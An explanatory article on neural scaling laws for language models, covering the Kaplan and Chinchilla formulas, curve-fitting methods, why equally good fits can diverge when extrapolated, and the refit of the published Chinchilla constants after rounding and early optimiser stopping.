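# Why fitted neural scaling laws can fail to extrapolate

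## What is a fitted scaling law, and what is it used for?

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to train it. To find one, researchers train a set of small networks, measure their performance, fit a curve to the measurements, and extend it to predict the performance of much larger networks. This practice became common among language model developers after 2020 and now guides decisions about training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Some forecasts have been accurate to within a fraction of a per cent. Others have been badly wrong even though the curve closely matched every small network. Such errors can come from how researchers trained the small networks or how they fitted the curve.

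### Loss, size, tokens and compute

The usual measure of performance is the loss. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent for the right token. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because the next word isn't always predictable.

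Model size, N, is the number of parameters that training adjusts. Training tokens, D, is the amount of text the network trains on, measured in tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs about 2N operations to process a token and about 4N for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. That makes 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two differed by no more than about 10 per cent. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to train a larger model on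 fewer tokens.

### The scaling ladder

The small training runs used to fit a scaling law are called its scaling ladder. The models on a ladder share an architecture, a data mixture and a training recipe, but differ in size and in the number of training tokens. Delphi, an open ladder from the Marin project, has runs ranging from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's public description of one of the ladder's models. Most ladders are shorter. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most of the papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50.

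Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so they cannot experiment at that scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise says that the company worked on predictability because extensive tuning of a model that large was not feasible. Developers therefore have to tune small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones.

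### The two formulas

Kaplan and colleagues found that when data was plentiful the loss fell as a power of model size, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, so that doubling the model multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They found similar power laws for tokens and for compute. Their joint formula is

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

with four constants to fit. N_c and D_c depend on the vocabulary and the tokenisation and have no deeper meaning. The two exponents set how fast the loss falls. The formula has no floor: with unlimited size and data it goes to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the real loss had to flatten out somewhere, but they saw no sign of it in their range.

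The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which people call the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it, puts the floor in:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the inherent unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, where A sets the size of the penalty and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for finite training data. A and B are large (Hoffmann and colleagues obtained about 406 and 411) because they multiply very small numbers, 1/N^α and 1/D^β.

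Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law after finding errors in the published constants, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these constants give a loss of about 1.97, made up of 1.817 from the floor E (92 per cent of the total), 0.081 from the model-size term and 0.075 from the data term. Doubling the number of parameters would cut the model-size term by about a fifth, or 0.017 nats.

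Theory gives some support for power laws of this kind, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derives several regimes of them. But theory does not supply the constants, which are fitted to the ladder of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues argued from simpler cases that both exponents might be near one half, but their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, cautions that a fitted power law summarises one regime and does not identify the mechanism behind it.

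### How the fitting works

The procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues is still the most common. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes it as the standard approach, and as a stage that researchers tend to treat as routine.

Each training run gives one data point, made up of the model's size, the number of training tokens and the final loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had over 400 runs. Any choice of the five constants gives a predicted loss for each run, and the residual is log(predicted loss) − log(observed loss). The logarithm makes the residual a relative error, so a residual of 0.01 means the prediction is about 1 per cent too high, whether the loss is 2 or 5.

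The Huber loss then turns each residual z into a penalty. (This "loss" measures the badness of the curve and has nothing to do with the network's own.)

½z² if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − ½δ) if |z| > δ, with δ = 0.001

The fit penalises small residuals by their square and larger ones in proportion to their size, so one bad run cannot pull the whole curve towards it. A run 2 per cent off the curve adds about a tenth of the penalty it would add under plain squares. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) note in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that the same architecture can differ by up to 3.5 per cent in loss from one random start to another. The threshold between small and large residuals is low enough that many residuals in a real series of training runs will exceed it.

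The fitting error is the sum of these penalties over all runs, and fitting means finding the five constants that minimise it. No formula gives them directly. The error can have several local minima, and a method that only moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B. From each point they ran L-BFGS, a local optimiser that uses the slope and a running estimate of the curvature to move downhill, and they kept the result with the lowest error. A finer grid makes the search more likely to find the true minimum, but can't prove that it has.

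Researchers fit these curves in different ways. Choshen and colleagues minimised plain squared errors in the loss and reported the same trends when they used the Huber loss instead. In 23 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, the researchers did not describe their curve fitting.

### Three approaches to one question

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal allocation, which is the split of a compute budget between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss.

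Approach 1 trained each model size for four different lengths and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it selected the run with the lowest loss. It then fitted a power law relating the model sizes of the selected runs to compute.

Approach 2 uses nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, with a range of model sizes trained at each. Models that are too small or too large for their budget have higher loss, so loss plotted against model size is U-shaped. A parabola fitted to each curve locates its lowest point, and a power law fitted to the nine low points estimates how the best model size grows with the budget.

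Approach 3 is the five-constant fit above, with all the final losses going in at once. The split follows by calculus.

The optimal model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 under Approaches 1, 2 and 3. Kaplan and colleagues had found C^0.73, and later researchers traced the gap mainly to differences in training and counting. Li and colleagues class Approaches 1 and 2 as "ratio optimization" and Approach 3 as "performance prediction". The first two give the split between model size and training data but don't predict the loss. They also have fewer constants to fit, and Li and colleagues recommend them when only the split is needed.

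### Deriving the best split

Since C = 6ND, the tokens are D = C/(6N). Put that into the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition for the minimum:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much loss a slightly larger model saves, and the right side how much the same percentage cut in tokens costs. At the best split the two cancel. Solving for N and D:

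N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

So the optimal model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). E doesn't affect either, and A and B affect them only through their ratio. If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.51, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.3 times larger, trained on about 3.1 times the tokens. The rule of Kaplan and colleagues calls for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the tokens. Under the refitted law, Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, nearly satisfies the optimality condition, with 0.0283 on the left side and 0.0275 on the right.

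### What people read off a fitted law

Researchers use a fitted scaling law to predict the loss at a larger scale, estimate the compute needed to reach a target loss, choose the best split of compute between model size and training data, and compare how two designs scale.

The simplest of these uses is forecasting the loss. OpenAI fitted a law of the form aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and reported that it matched the final loss with high accuracy. The Marin team registered a forecast in advance for its largest Delphi run, a 25-billion-parameter model. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

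To estimate the compute needed for a target loss, one solves the law for C. Along the optimal split, both penalty terms shrink at the same rate, and L − E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This exponent is about 0.154 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. That small difference changes the compute needed to halve the reducible loss from about 91 times the original amount to about 49 times. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds exponents near 0.05 in nearly all studies that leave out the floor, E. Those exponents describe the decline of the whole loss, so they aren't directly comparable with the other two.

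The Chinchilla law became famous for its estimate of the best way to split training compute between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model they could train with the compute used for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on more than four times as many tokens as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation.

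To compare designs, researchers fit a scaling law to each and estimate how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes doing this with a series of small models, and concludes that the company's new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick. These comparisons can mislead because the curves can cross. A design that does worse at every size tested may still do better at full scale if its loss falls faster, and the comparison then depends entirely on extrapolation beyond the data.

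### Inside and outside the ladder

A law interpolates when it predicts a run within the range of its ladder, and extrapolates when the run lies beyond it. Nearly all the value of a scaling law comes from extrapolation. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted 81 Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and held out seven larger ones, the largest at 333 times the top budget in the fit. In tests that left out one budget at a time within the 81 runs, its predictor, a Chinchilla law plus a machine-learned correction, missed by 0.0044 nats on average. On the larger runs it missed by 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. The Chinchilla law alone, fitted to the same 81 runs, missed the seven larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, while the Marin team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018.

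In-sample error is a law's error on the runs used to fit it, and held-out error is its error on runs left out of the fit. Held-out runs test extrapolation only if they lie outside the range of the fitted runs, so Choshen and colleagues held out the largest models in each family. Their best error was typically about 4 per cent, close to the variation between repeated runs.

The word "overfitting" has two meanings in this literature. A network overfits when it does well on its training text and worse on new text. Kaplan and colleagues use the word this way, and found that the penalty depends on the ratio N^0.74/D. A scaling law overfits when its constants match noise or quirks in the training runs used to fit it, so its error is low on those runs and higher on held-out ones. This can happen even when none of the networks overfit. When Hoffmann and colleagues were choosing δ, they found that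 larger values made the curve overfit the low-compute runs and predict larger held-out runs poorly.

Overfitting is also different from misspecification, where the formula has the wrong shape for the regime in question. More runs over the same range will average out noise, but they won't correct a wrong shape. Kaplan and colleagues' formula fit their results very well except on the runs where they had cut the data by a factor of 1,024, to about 20 million tokens. They suspected that such tiny datasets were in a different regime that their formula did not describe.

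## How can two fits match the same training runs and disagree at larger scale?

Two laws can share a formula, fit the same ladder almost equally well, and still part company beyond it. A case with one variable shows how. Let x be training compute in multiples of the smallest run, and let the ladder end at x = 100. Two laws describe it:

Law 1: L = 1.8 + 2.2x^−0.18

Law 2: L = 1.6 + 2.4x^−0.1578

| Compute x | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 2 minus law 1 |
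|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 3.254 | 3.269 | +0.015 |
| 100 | 2.760 | 2.760 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 2.434 | 2.407 | −0.028 |
| 30,000 | 2.144 | 2.072 | −0.072 |

The two curves stay within 0.5 per cent of each other, or less than 0.016 nats, across the whole ladder. Real runs scatter by about that much. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set the noise in one of its simulations at 0.01 to 0.05 nats to match the scatter in published ladders. A researcher with a modest number of such runs would have no good reason to prefer either law.

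At x = 30,000, which is 300 times the largest run in the ladder, the two loss forecasts differ by 3.4 per cent. The forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ far more. Law 1 predicts a loss of 1.9 at about 29 million times the compute of the smallest run, and law 2 predicts it at about 530,000 times, a 54-fold difference. Law 2 predicts a loss of 1.7 at about 560 million times the smallest run's compute, but under law 1 no amount of compute reaches that loss, because the floor is 1.8.

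### How the constants make up for one another

Plot the loss against ln x. The reducible loss, L − E, equals Ax^−b, where b is the exponent. The slope of the curve is b times that amount (downwards), and the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is b² times that amount. So at every point

E = L − slope²/curvature

The estimate of the floor therefore depends on the curvature of the fitted curve, which is harder to measure than its level or slope. Measuring the level takes one run, the slope two, and the curvature at least three, and small errors in the runs can easily hide the curvature. At x = 1, the two laws differ by 4 per cent in slope and 16 per cent in curvature, which is enough to put their floors 0.2 nats apart.

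The formula also explains why the data constrain E only weakly until the curve starts to flatten. Suppose law 1 is true and a researcher underestimates the curvature by 10 per cent. The estimate of E is then 0.24 too low at x = 1, where the reducible loss is 2.2, but only 0.11 too low at x = 100 and 0.04 too low at x = 30,000. Runs with a loss close to E would determine it accurately, but those are the expensive runs that the law was meant to replace.

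A fit with the wrong floor, E, also needs the wrong exponent to match the same runs. If a fitter fixes E in advance and makes the curve pass through law 1's values at both ends of the ladder, E = 2.0 requires an exponent of 0.21, E = 1.6 requires 0.158, and E = 0 requires 0.081. The E = 0 curve misses the middle of the ladder by about 2 per cent, so a careful set of runs can rule it out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows the same trade-off in real models by refitting six from Pythia, an open family of language models that all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold.

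Less drastic changes have the same effect. In an appendix, Czech and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law twice to the same 217 runs from Hoffmann and colleagues, all below 10^21 FLOP. Minimising squared errors gave E = 1.905, with exponents of 0.351 for model size and 0.459 for tokens. Minimising the Huber loss gave E = 1.827, with exponents of 0.324 and 0.408. As in the toy example, the fit with the higher floor has the steeper exponents. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the two fits' predicted losses differ by 0.003 nats. For Chinchilla, which used nearly 600 times the 10^21 FLOP limit, they predict 2.023 and 1.981. A loss of 1.9 is below the first fit's floor, so only the second fit predicts that a model could reach it. The disagreement can be much larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei found fits to four real ladders that matched the data equally well but differed by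 factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a target loss.

If the floor E causes the problem, one remedy is to remove it from the fit. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) does this by fitting the difference in loss between two runs, using every pair in which one run had at least as large a model, at least as many tokens and a lower loss than the other. E cancels in the difference, so the fit determines only A, B, α and β. E is then the median of what remains after subtracting the fitted terms from the losses. With the Chinchilla law, this method reduced the average error on the largest held-out runs from 2.46 to 0.79 per cent on Farseer, a public grid of runs, and from 5.17 to 3.67 per cent on the team's own grid.

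Videau and colleagues conclude that much of the law's extrapolation error comes from a poorly determined E. But on Farseer, the change raised the error in forecasts for longer training from 1.98 to 2.61 per cent, and on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, it raised the error in forecasts for the largest model from 1.16 to 1.52 per cent. Videau and colleagues also note that working with pairs gives the extreme runs more weight, so the floor may not account for all the gains.

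A and B can also compensate for each other, so a fit may predict loss correctly but recommend the wrong number of tokens per parameter. Suppose that every run on a ladder has 20 tokens per parameter and that both exponents are 0.35. Then B/D^β is 0.35B/N^α, and the ladder determines only the sum A + 0.35B. Raising B by 100 and lowering A by 35 leaves every predicted loss on the ladder almost unchanged. But if A began at 500 and B at 2,000, the recommended ratio would rise from about 52 tokens per parameter to about 74. More runs at the same ratio would not help. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) recommends adding runs at another ratio when a ladder doesn't separate A and B well enough.

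### Steep and flat directions

Researchers usually quantify this kind of compensation with the Hessian of the fitting error, which is the matrix of the error's second derivatives with respect to the constants (five by five for the Chinchilla law). At the best fit, each eigenvector of the Hessian is a particular combination of changes to the constants, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the error curves upwards in that direction. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The error surface around the best fit is shaped like a round bowl when the condition number is 1 and like a long, narrow valley when it is very large.

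Czech and colleagues calculated the Hessian of the fitting error for noise-free losses generated from a hypothetical Chinchilla law with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155. They used 15 model sizes at each of five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. The eigenvalues ranged from about 8 × 10^−6 to 3 × 10^6, giving a condition number of about 3.5 × 10^11. The parameters therefore have to move about 600,000 times further along the flattest direction than along the steepest to raise the fitting error by the same amount. The two flattest directions lay almost entirely along the coefficients A and B, while the exponents dominated the steepest ones.

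Physicists and biologists had already found this geometry in their own models. In *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009) describe models with tens of constants that take weeks to fit by hand, and whose fitted constants still can't be trusted. They and their collaborators call such models sloppy, because a few "stiff" combinations of constants control almost everything the model predicts for the data and the other combinations hardly matter. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (2010), they illustrate this by fitting the sum of two decaying exponentials to three data points. On a map of the fitting error, the good fits lie along a long, narrow canyon. For three larger models, they found eigenvalues spanning 15 to 17 orders of magnitude.

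The Chinchilla law is a constant plus two decaying exponentials in the logarithms of model size and tokens, since N^−α equals e^(−α ln N). Fitting it is closely related to fitting a sum of exponentials. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) call that a classic problem in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* and include it among their sloppy examples. Fitting a plane to data isn't sloppy, because all combinations of its constants affect the fit about equally. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* traces sloppiness to groups of constants that have nearly the same effect on the predictions and so are effectively redundant.

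The 2009 paper explains the pattern by treating fitting as a kind of interpolation. A smooth curve that passes through a few points can vary little between them. Once the data determine three or four combinations of constants, more points nearby add almost no information about the remaining combinations, which can still vary widely. Transtrum and colleagues conclude that a model can predict new experiments well even when its constants are badly determined. Gutenkunst and colleagues agree, provided that the errors in the constants line up with the flat directions.

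Both conclusions depend on where the new run lies. Inside the ladder, data on both sides constrain the curve, which is why the two laws at the start of this section agree so well between x = 1 and x = 100. At x = 30,000, there are no data at larger x to constrain the curve, and combinations of constants that made little difference on the ladder begin to change the forecast.

### What a better optimiser can and cannot do

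A long flat valley is hard to search. The L-BFGS optimiser usually stops when its progress becomes small. According to Czech and colleagues, this often happens after it has settled the exponents but before it has found the right A and B. The 2009 study tested BFGS, a close relative of L-BFGS, on a sum of four exponentials from deliberately awkward starting points. BFGS found the best fit 8 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the best method tested.

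Variable projection gets round the problem by searching over fewer constants. *A Generalized Variable Projection Algorithm for Least Squares Problems* (2024), a paper on atmospheric measurements, credits the idea to Golub and Pereyra in 1973. Once α and β have fixed values, the Chinchilla law is an ordinary linear regression. For each run, N^−α and D^−β are known numbers, and E, A and B are the coefficients. The method goes like this:

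1. Choose a pair of exponents (α, β).
2. Solve for the best E, A and B by linear least squares, which takes one step and needs no starting guess.
3. Record the error that remains.
4. Adjust α and β to reduce that error, and repeat.

Variable projection leaves the optimiser two constants to search over instead of five. In Czech and colleagues' example, this reduced the condition number from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. It also allows a more thorough search, since 1,024 starting points cover 32 values of each of the two exponents but only four values of each constant when all five are searched. On noise-free data, variable projection recovered all five constants to within about 10^−7 per cent, compared with about 10^−5 per cent for a direct search with exact gradients and about 10^−3 per cent for one with approximate gradients.

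These gains are only computational. A direct search that works properly reaches the same minimum, and neither method changes how precisely the runs determine the constants. Part of the huge condition number comes only from the choice of units. Counting parameters in millions instead of ones changes A from several hundred to about 4 and changes the Hessian a great deal, but it doesn't change any curve the law can produce. If each run has random errors of 0.01 nats, the smallest eigenvalue implies a standard error of about 5 in the less well-determined of A and B, which are usually in the hundreds or thousands. Those 75 simulated runs, spread over four orders of magnitude in compute, were therefore informative even though the objective was very hard to minimize.

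A fitting problem can also have the best possible condition number and still need a lot of data to distinguish the two laws. In the one-variable example, variable projection solves for E and A and leaves only the exponent to search over, and a problem with one unknown has a condition number of exactly 1. Suppose that law 1 is true and a fitter holds the exponent at law 2's value of 0.1578. With the best E and A, the fitted curve misses the truth by about 0.005 nats on average. If each run has a random error of 0.02 nats, it takes about 70 runs, spread evenly along the ladder, before the wrong exponent fits worse by two standard errors. Most ladders of known length in the survey by Li and colleagues have fewer runs than that.

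According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, the condition number depends only on the formula and the choice of runs, while the variance of the fitted constants also grows with the square of the noise. Simulations by Czech and colleagues support this. With a symmetric law, well-placed runs and noise of 0.01 to 0.05 nats, variable projection estimated the compute-optimal split about as precisely as the ordinary five-constant fit.

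They also ran a harsher test, with unequal exponents, badly centred runs and noise of 0.05 to 0.2 nats, fitting each method to 9,216 simulated ladders. Typical errors were again similar. The worst error in the exponent for model size was 34 per cent with variable projection, 44 per cent with the standard Chinchilla procedure and 296 per cent with a single random starting point. So a good optimiser does prevent some disasters, and since a developer normally fits a ladder once, that matters. But a 34 per cent error means that a true exponent of 0.25 could come out as 0.335, and it remained after the numerical problem had gone. (That noise is several times what the group saw in most real ladders, so the figure is on the pessimistic side.)

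### How errors grow with distance

How much does a small error in one run change a forecast? Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, answer this exactly for a simplified law without a floor, L = Ax^−b. In logarithms it is a straight line. Let u be the logarithm of the scale and y the logarithm of the loss, and fit the line to K scales by ordinary least squares. The forecast at a new scale u* is then a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weight on measurement j is

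h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average of the u values and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. An error of 1 per cent in the loss at scale j changes the forecast by h_j per cent.

A measurement in the middle of the ladder has u_j = ū, so its weight is 1/K at any distance to the target. The weights at the two ends have opposite signs and grow in magnitude as the target moves farther away. Lourie and colleagues calculate weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for four equally spaced scales and a target one step beyond the last. The table uses their formula for models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, each about twice the size of the last, with training tokens growing in proportion.

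| Model size to predict | Weight on 4M | Weight on 8M | Weight on 17M | Weight on 34M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 268 million | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 69 billion | −3.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

If the loss at 34 million parameters is 1 per cent too high, the forecast for a 69-billion-parameter model is 4 per cent too high. If the loss at 4 million is 1 per cent too high, the forecast is 3.5 per cent too low. Poorly tuned small models have losses above their best, which makes the forecast too optimistic. The weights in each row add up to 1, so an error common to all the runs does not grow in the forecast, but errors at the ends that tilt the line do.

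Lourie and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive a formula for dividing a tuning budget among scales, based on how much each scale influences the forecast and how much compute its runs take. When a run at each scale takes more than twice the compute of a run at the scale below, the largest scale should get fewer runs than the second largest but more total compute. They have not yet tried the scheme on real scaling ladders.

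The straight-line argument holds exactly only when the floor is zero or already known. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise describes uncertainty growing with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and points out that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty, tied to the errors in the amplitude and the exponent. An error in A or the exponent affects only the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as x grows, but an error in E shifts the forecast by its full amount at every scale. The gap between the two laws above widens from 0.028 at x = 1,000 to 0.072 at x = 30,000, and eventually approaches 0.2, the difference between their floors.

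Lourie and colleagues found this disagreement in real training runs. They drew separate samples of their experiments, with 128 runs at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to the best results in each sample. The runs differed mainly in settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, and their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The samples came from the same experiments and the fits used the same formula, so the difference between the laws was sampling error. They conclude that estimates of the irreducible loss aren't reliable until the law begins to saturate.

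Their laws extrapolated well over shorter distances. A law fitted to all the runs from those four sizes predicted the best loss of a 268-million-parameter model to within about 0.005 bits per character. That model is eight times the size of any in the fit and took about 64 times the compute.

The floor matters most when researchers use fitted laws to choose between designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise the signal before each block of computation (pre-norm) with transformers that normalise it afterwards (post-norm). They fitted laws to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. With a separate floor E for each design, the fits predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested, but with a shared E they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. Both versions of the fit predicted the 134-million-parameter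 models about equally well, so the check could not show which was right. They preferred pre-norm because it did better in the range where they had data and was easier to tune.

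## What went wrong with the published Chinchilla constants?

Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla constants in March 2022, and researchers relied on them for two years. In April 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, refitted the law and found that the original constants described the runs badly and implied the wrong split between model size and tokens. The runs had a clear best fit, but the original team missed it because their optimiser stopped too soon. They then rounded the constants for print, which made the fit worse again. The error was therefore not overfitting, which might be suspected in a law with five constants and many nearly equal fits.

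### Recovering the runs from a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues did not release their results as a table, but one of their figures shows the runs as coloured dots, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and final loss as the colour. The figure is a vector graphic, so its file stores the position and colour of every dot. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the file to a text format and read off each dot's coordinates, which gave them the compute and model size, and from those they calculated the number of tokens. They matched each dot's colour to the figure's colour bar, which covers losses from 2 to 5 in 256 steps, so they could read each loss to within about 0.01 nats.

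They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five from the main fit. These five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of models with similar compute. Including them raised E to 1.89 and the data exponent to 0.45, and made B almost impossible to estimate (about 12,500, with a standard error of about 61,600). The published constants fitted the data badly with or without these five runs.

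The model sizes were harder to read from the figure than the compute values because their axis has no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues worked out its scale from the printed labels and had to estimate the height of the text. A blog post, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), read the original file directly and found the same compute values but model sizes that differed by about 10 per cent. Its author had assumed that a dashed line in the figure marked exactly 40 billion parameters, but concluded after an exchange with Besiroglu and Erdil that the line is at 39.55 billion, which is enough to explain the difference. The choice of sizes hardly affects the fit. With the blog's sizes, A rose from 514.0 to 548.5, but E and both exponents stayed the same to two decimal places.

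### The two sets of constants

The table gives the constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them, the more precise values in their paper's source file, and the values from the refit to 240 runs. The standard errors come from bootstrapping, or refitting the law to random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the constants vary.

| Constant | Published | Published, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
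|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β), the growth of the best model size with compute | 0.452 | 0.457 | 0.512 | 0.018 |

B changed the most, by a factor of five, but its standard error is so large that the change isn't statistically significant. This is again because the fitting error has a flat direction, along which B can change a lot with little effect on the fit if the other constants change with it. The significant changes are in E and β, which both moved by about four standard errors.

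Besiroglu and colleagues also tested the published constants together, using a likelihood-ratio test. They assumed that the probability of a miss is proportional to e raised to minus its Huber penalty, so the constants with the lowest total penalty also make the observed losses most probable. They fitted the runs once with all five constants free, and once with the constants fixed at their published values and only the assumed amount of noise free to adjust. If the published constants were right, twice the gap between the two log-likelihoods would follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom and would average about 5. The actual gap had a p-value below 10^−135. Both fits use the same formula, so the test can't show whether the formula is right.

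The refit was closer to the data on 90 per cent of the runs. Predictions from the published constants were off by 0.05 on average, more than three times the largest error that reading the colours could introduce. The floor, E, was not the only problem, because when Besiroglu and colleagues adjusted it to make the average error zero, the remaining errors were still much more spread out than those of the refit.

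### What the rounding did

Most of this poor fit came from rounding. The law raises the number of tokens, D, to the power β, and D is so large that a tiny change in β has a large effect. Printing 0.28 instead of 0.2849 multiplies the data term by D^0.0049. At 10^11 tokens that factor is 1.13, so the data term comes out at 0.342 nats instead of the 0.302 given by the unrounded constants. At that scale, an error of 0.001 in β changes the data term by about 2.5 per cent. Two decimal places are enough to describe how fast the loss falls, but calculating a loss requires about four.

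Rounding α from 0.3392 to 0.34 had a much smaller effect in the other direction, lowering the model-size term by a little under 2 per cent for a model with a billion parameters.

Rounding doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Even with the unrounded constants, the law fitted significantly worse than the best fit, and its data exponent was 0.285, compared with 0.366 in the refit.

### Why the optimiser stopped early

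According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the Chinchilla team attributed the remaining problems to their optimiser stopping before it reached the best constants. The team had averaged the Huber penalties over the runs, although the paper's formula sums them, and had left the optimiser's stopping tolerances at their defaults.

Averaging the penalties over runs instead of summing them divides the whole error surface by the number of runs, which leaves the minimum in place but makes the surface much shallower. A run that lies 1 per cent off the curve adds a penalty of about 0.00001. For 400 such runs the sum is about 0.004, while the average is still 0.00001. An optimiser such as L-BFGS stops when the slope or the latest improvement falls below a fixed threshold, so on a surface this shallow it can stop far from the minimum.

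Starting from a grid of 4,500 points did not help, because the same threshold ended the search from every one of them. Repeating both errors together on the reconstructed runs reproduces the published constants, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis and suggests that the reconstruction is close to the original data.

The long, flat valley in the error surface made it more likely that the optimiser would stop too early. Stopping early often distorts only A and B, but in the Chinchilla fit β and E were also well off. A formula with fewer constants would have been less prone to this error, but running the optimiser to convergence was enough to fix the five-constant fit.

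### The interval that was too narrow

The published error range should have raised doubts earlier. For the exponent that governs the best model size, a = β/(α+β), Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 100 bootstrap samples. That range was only 0.001 wide, and it didn't overlap the ranges from the two methods it supposedly agreed with, which were 0.488 to 0.502 for Approach 1 and 0.462 to 0.534 for Approach 2.

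The published numbers were also inconsistent with one another. The exponent for tokens, b, must equal 1 − a, so its published range of 0.542 to 0.543 implies that a is between 0.457 and 0.458. The unrounded constants give a = 0.4565, which is outside the published range for a.

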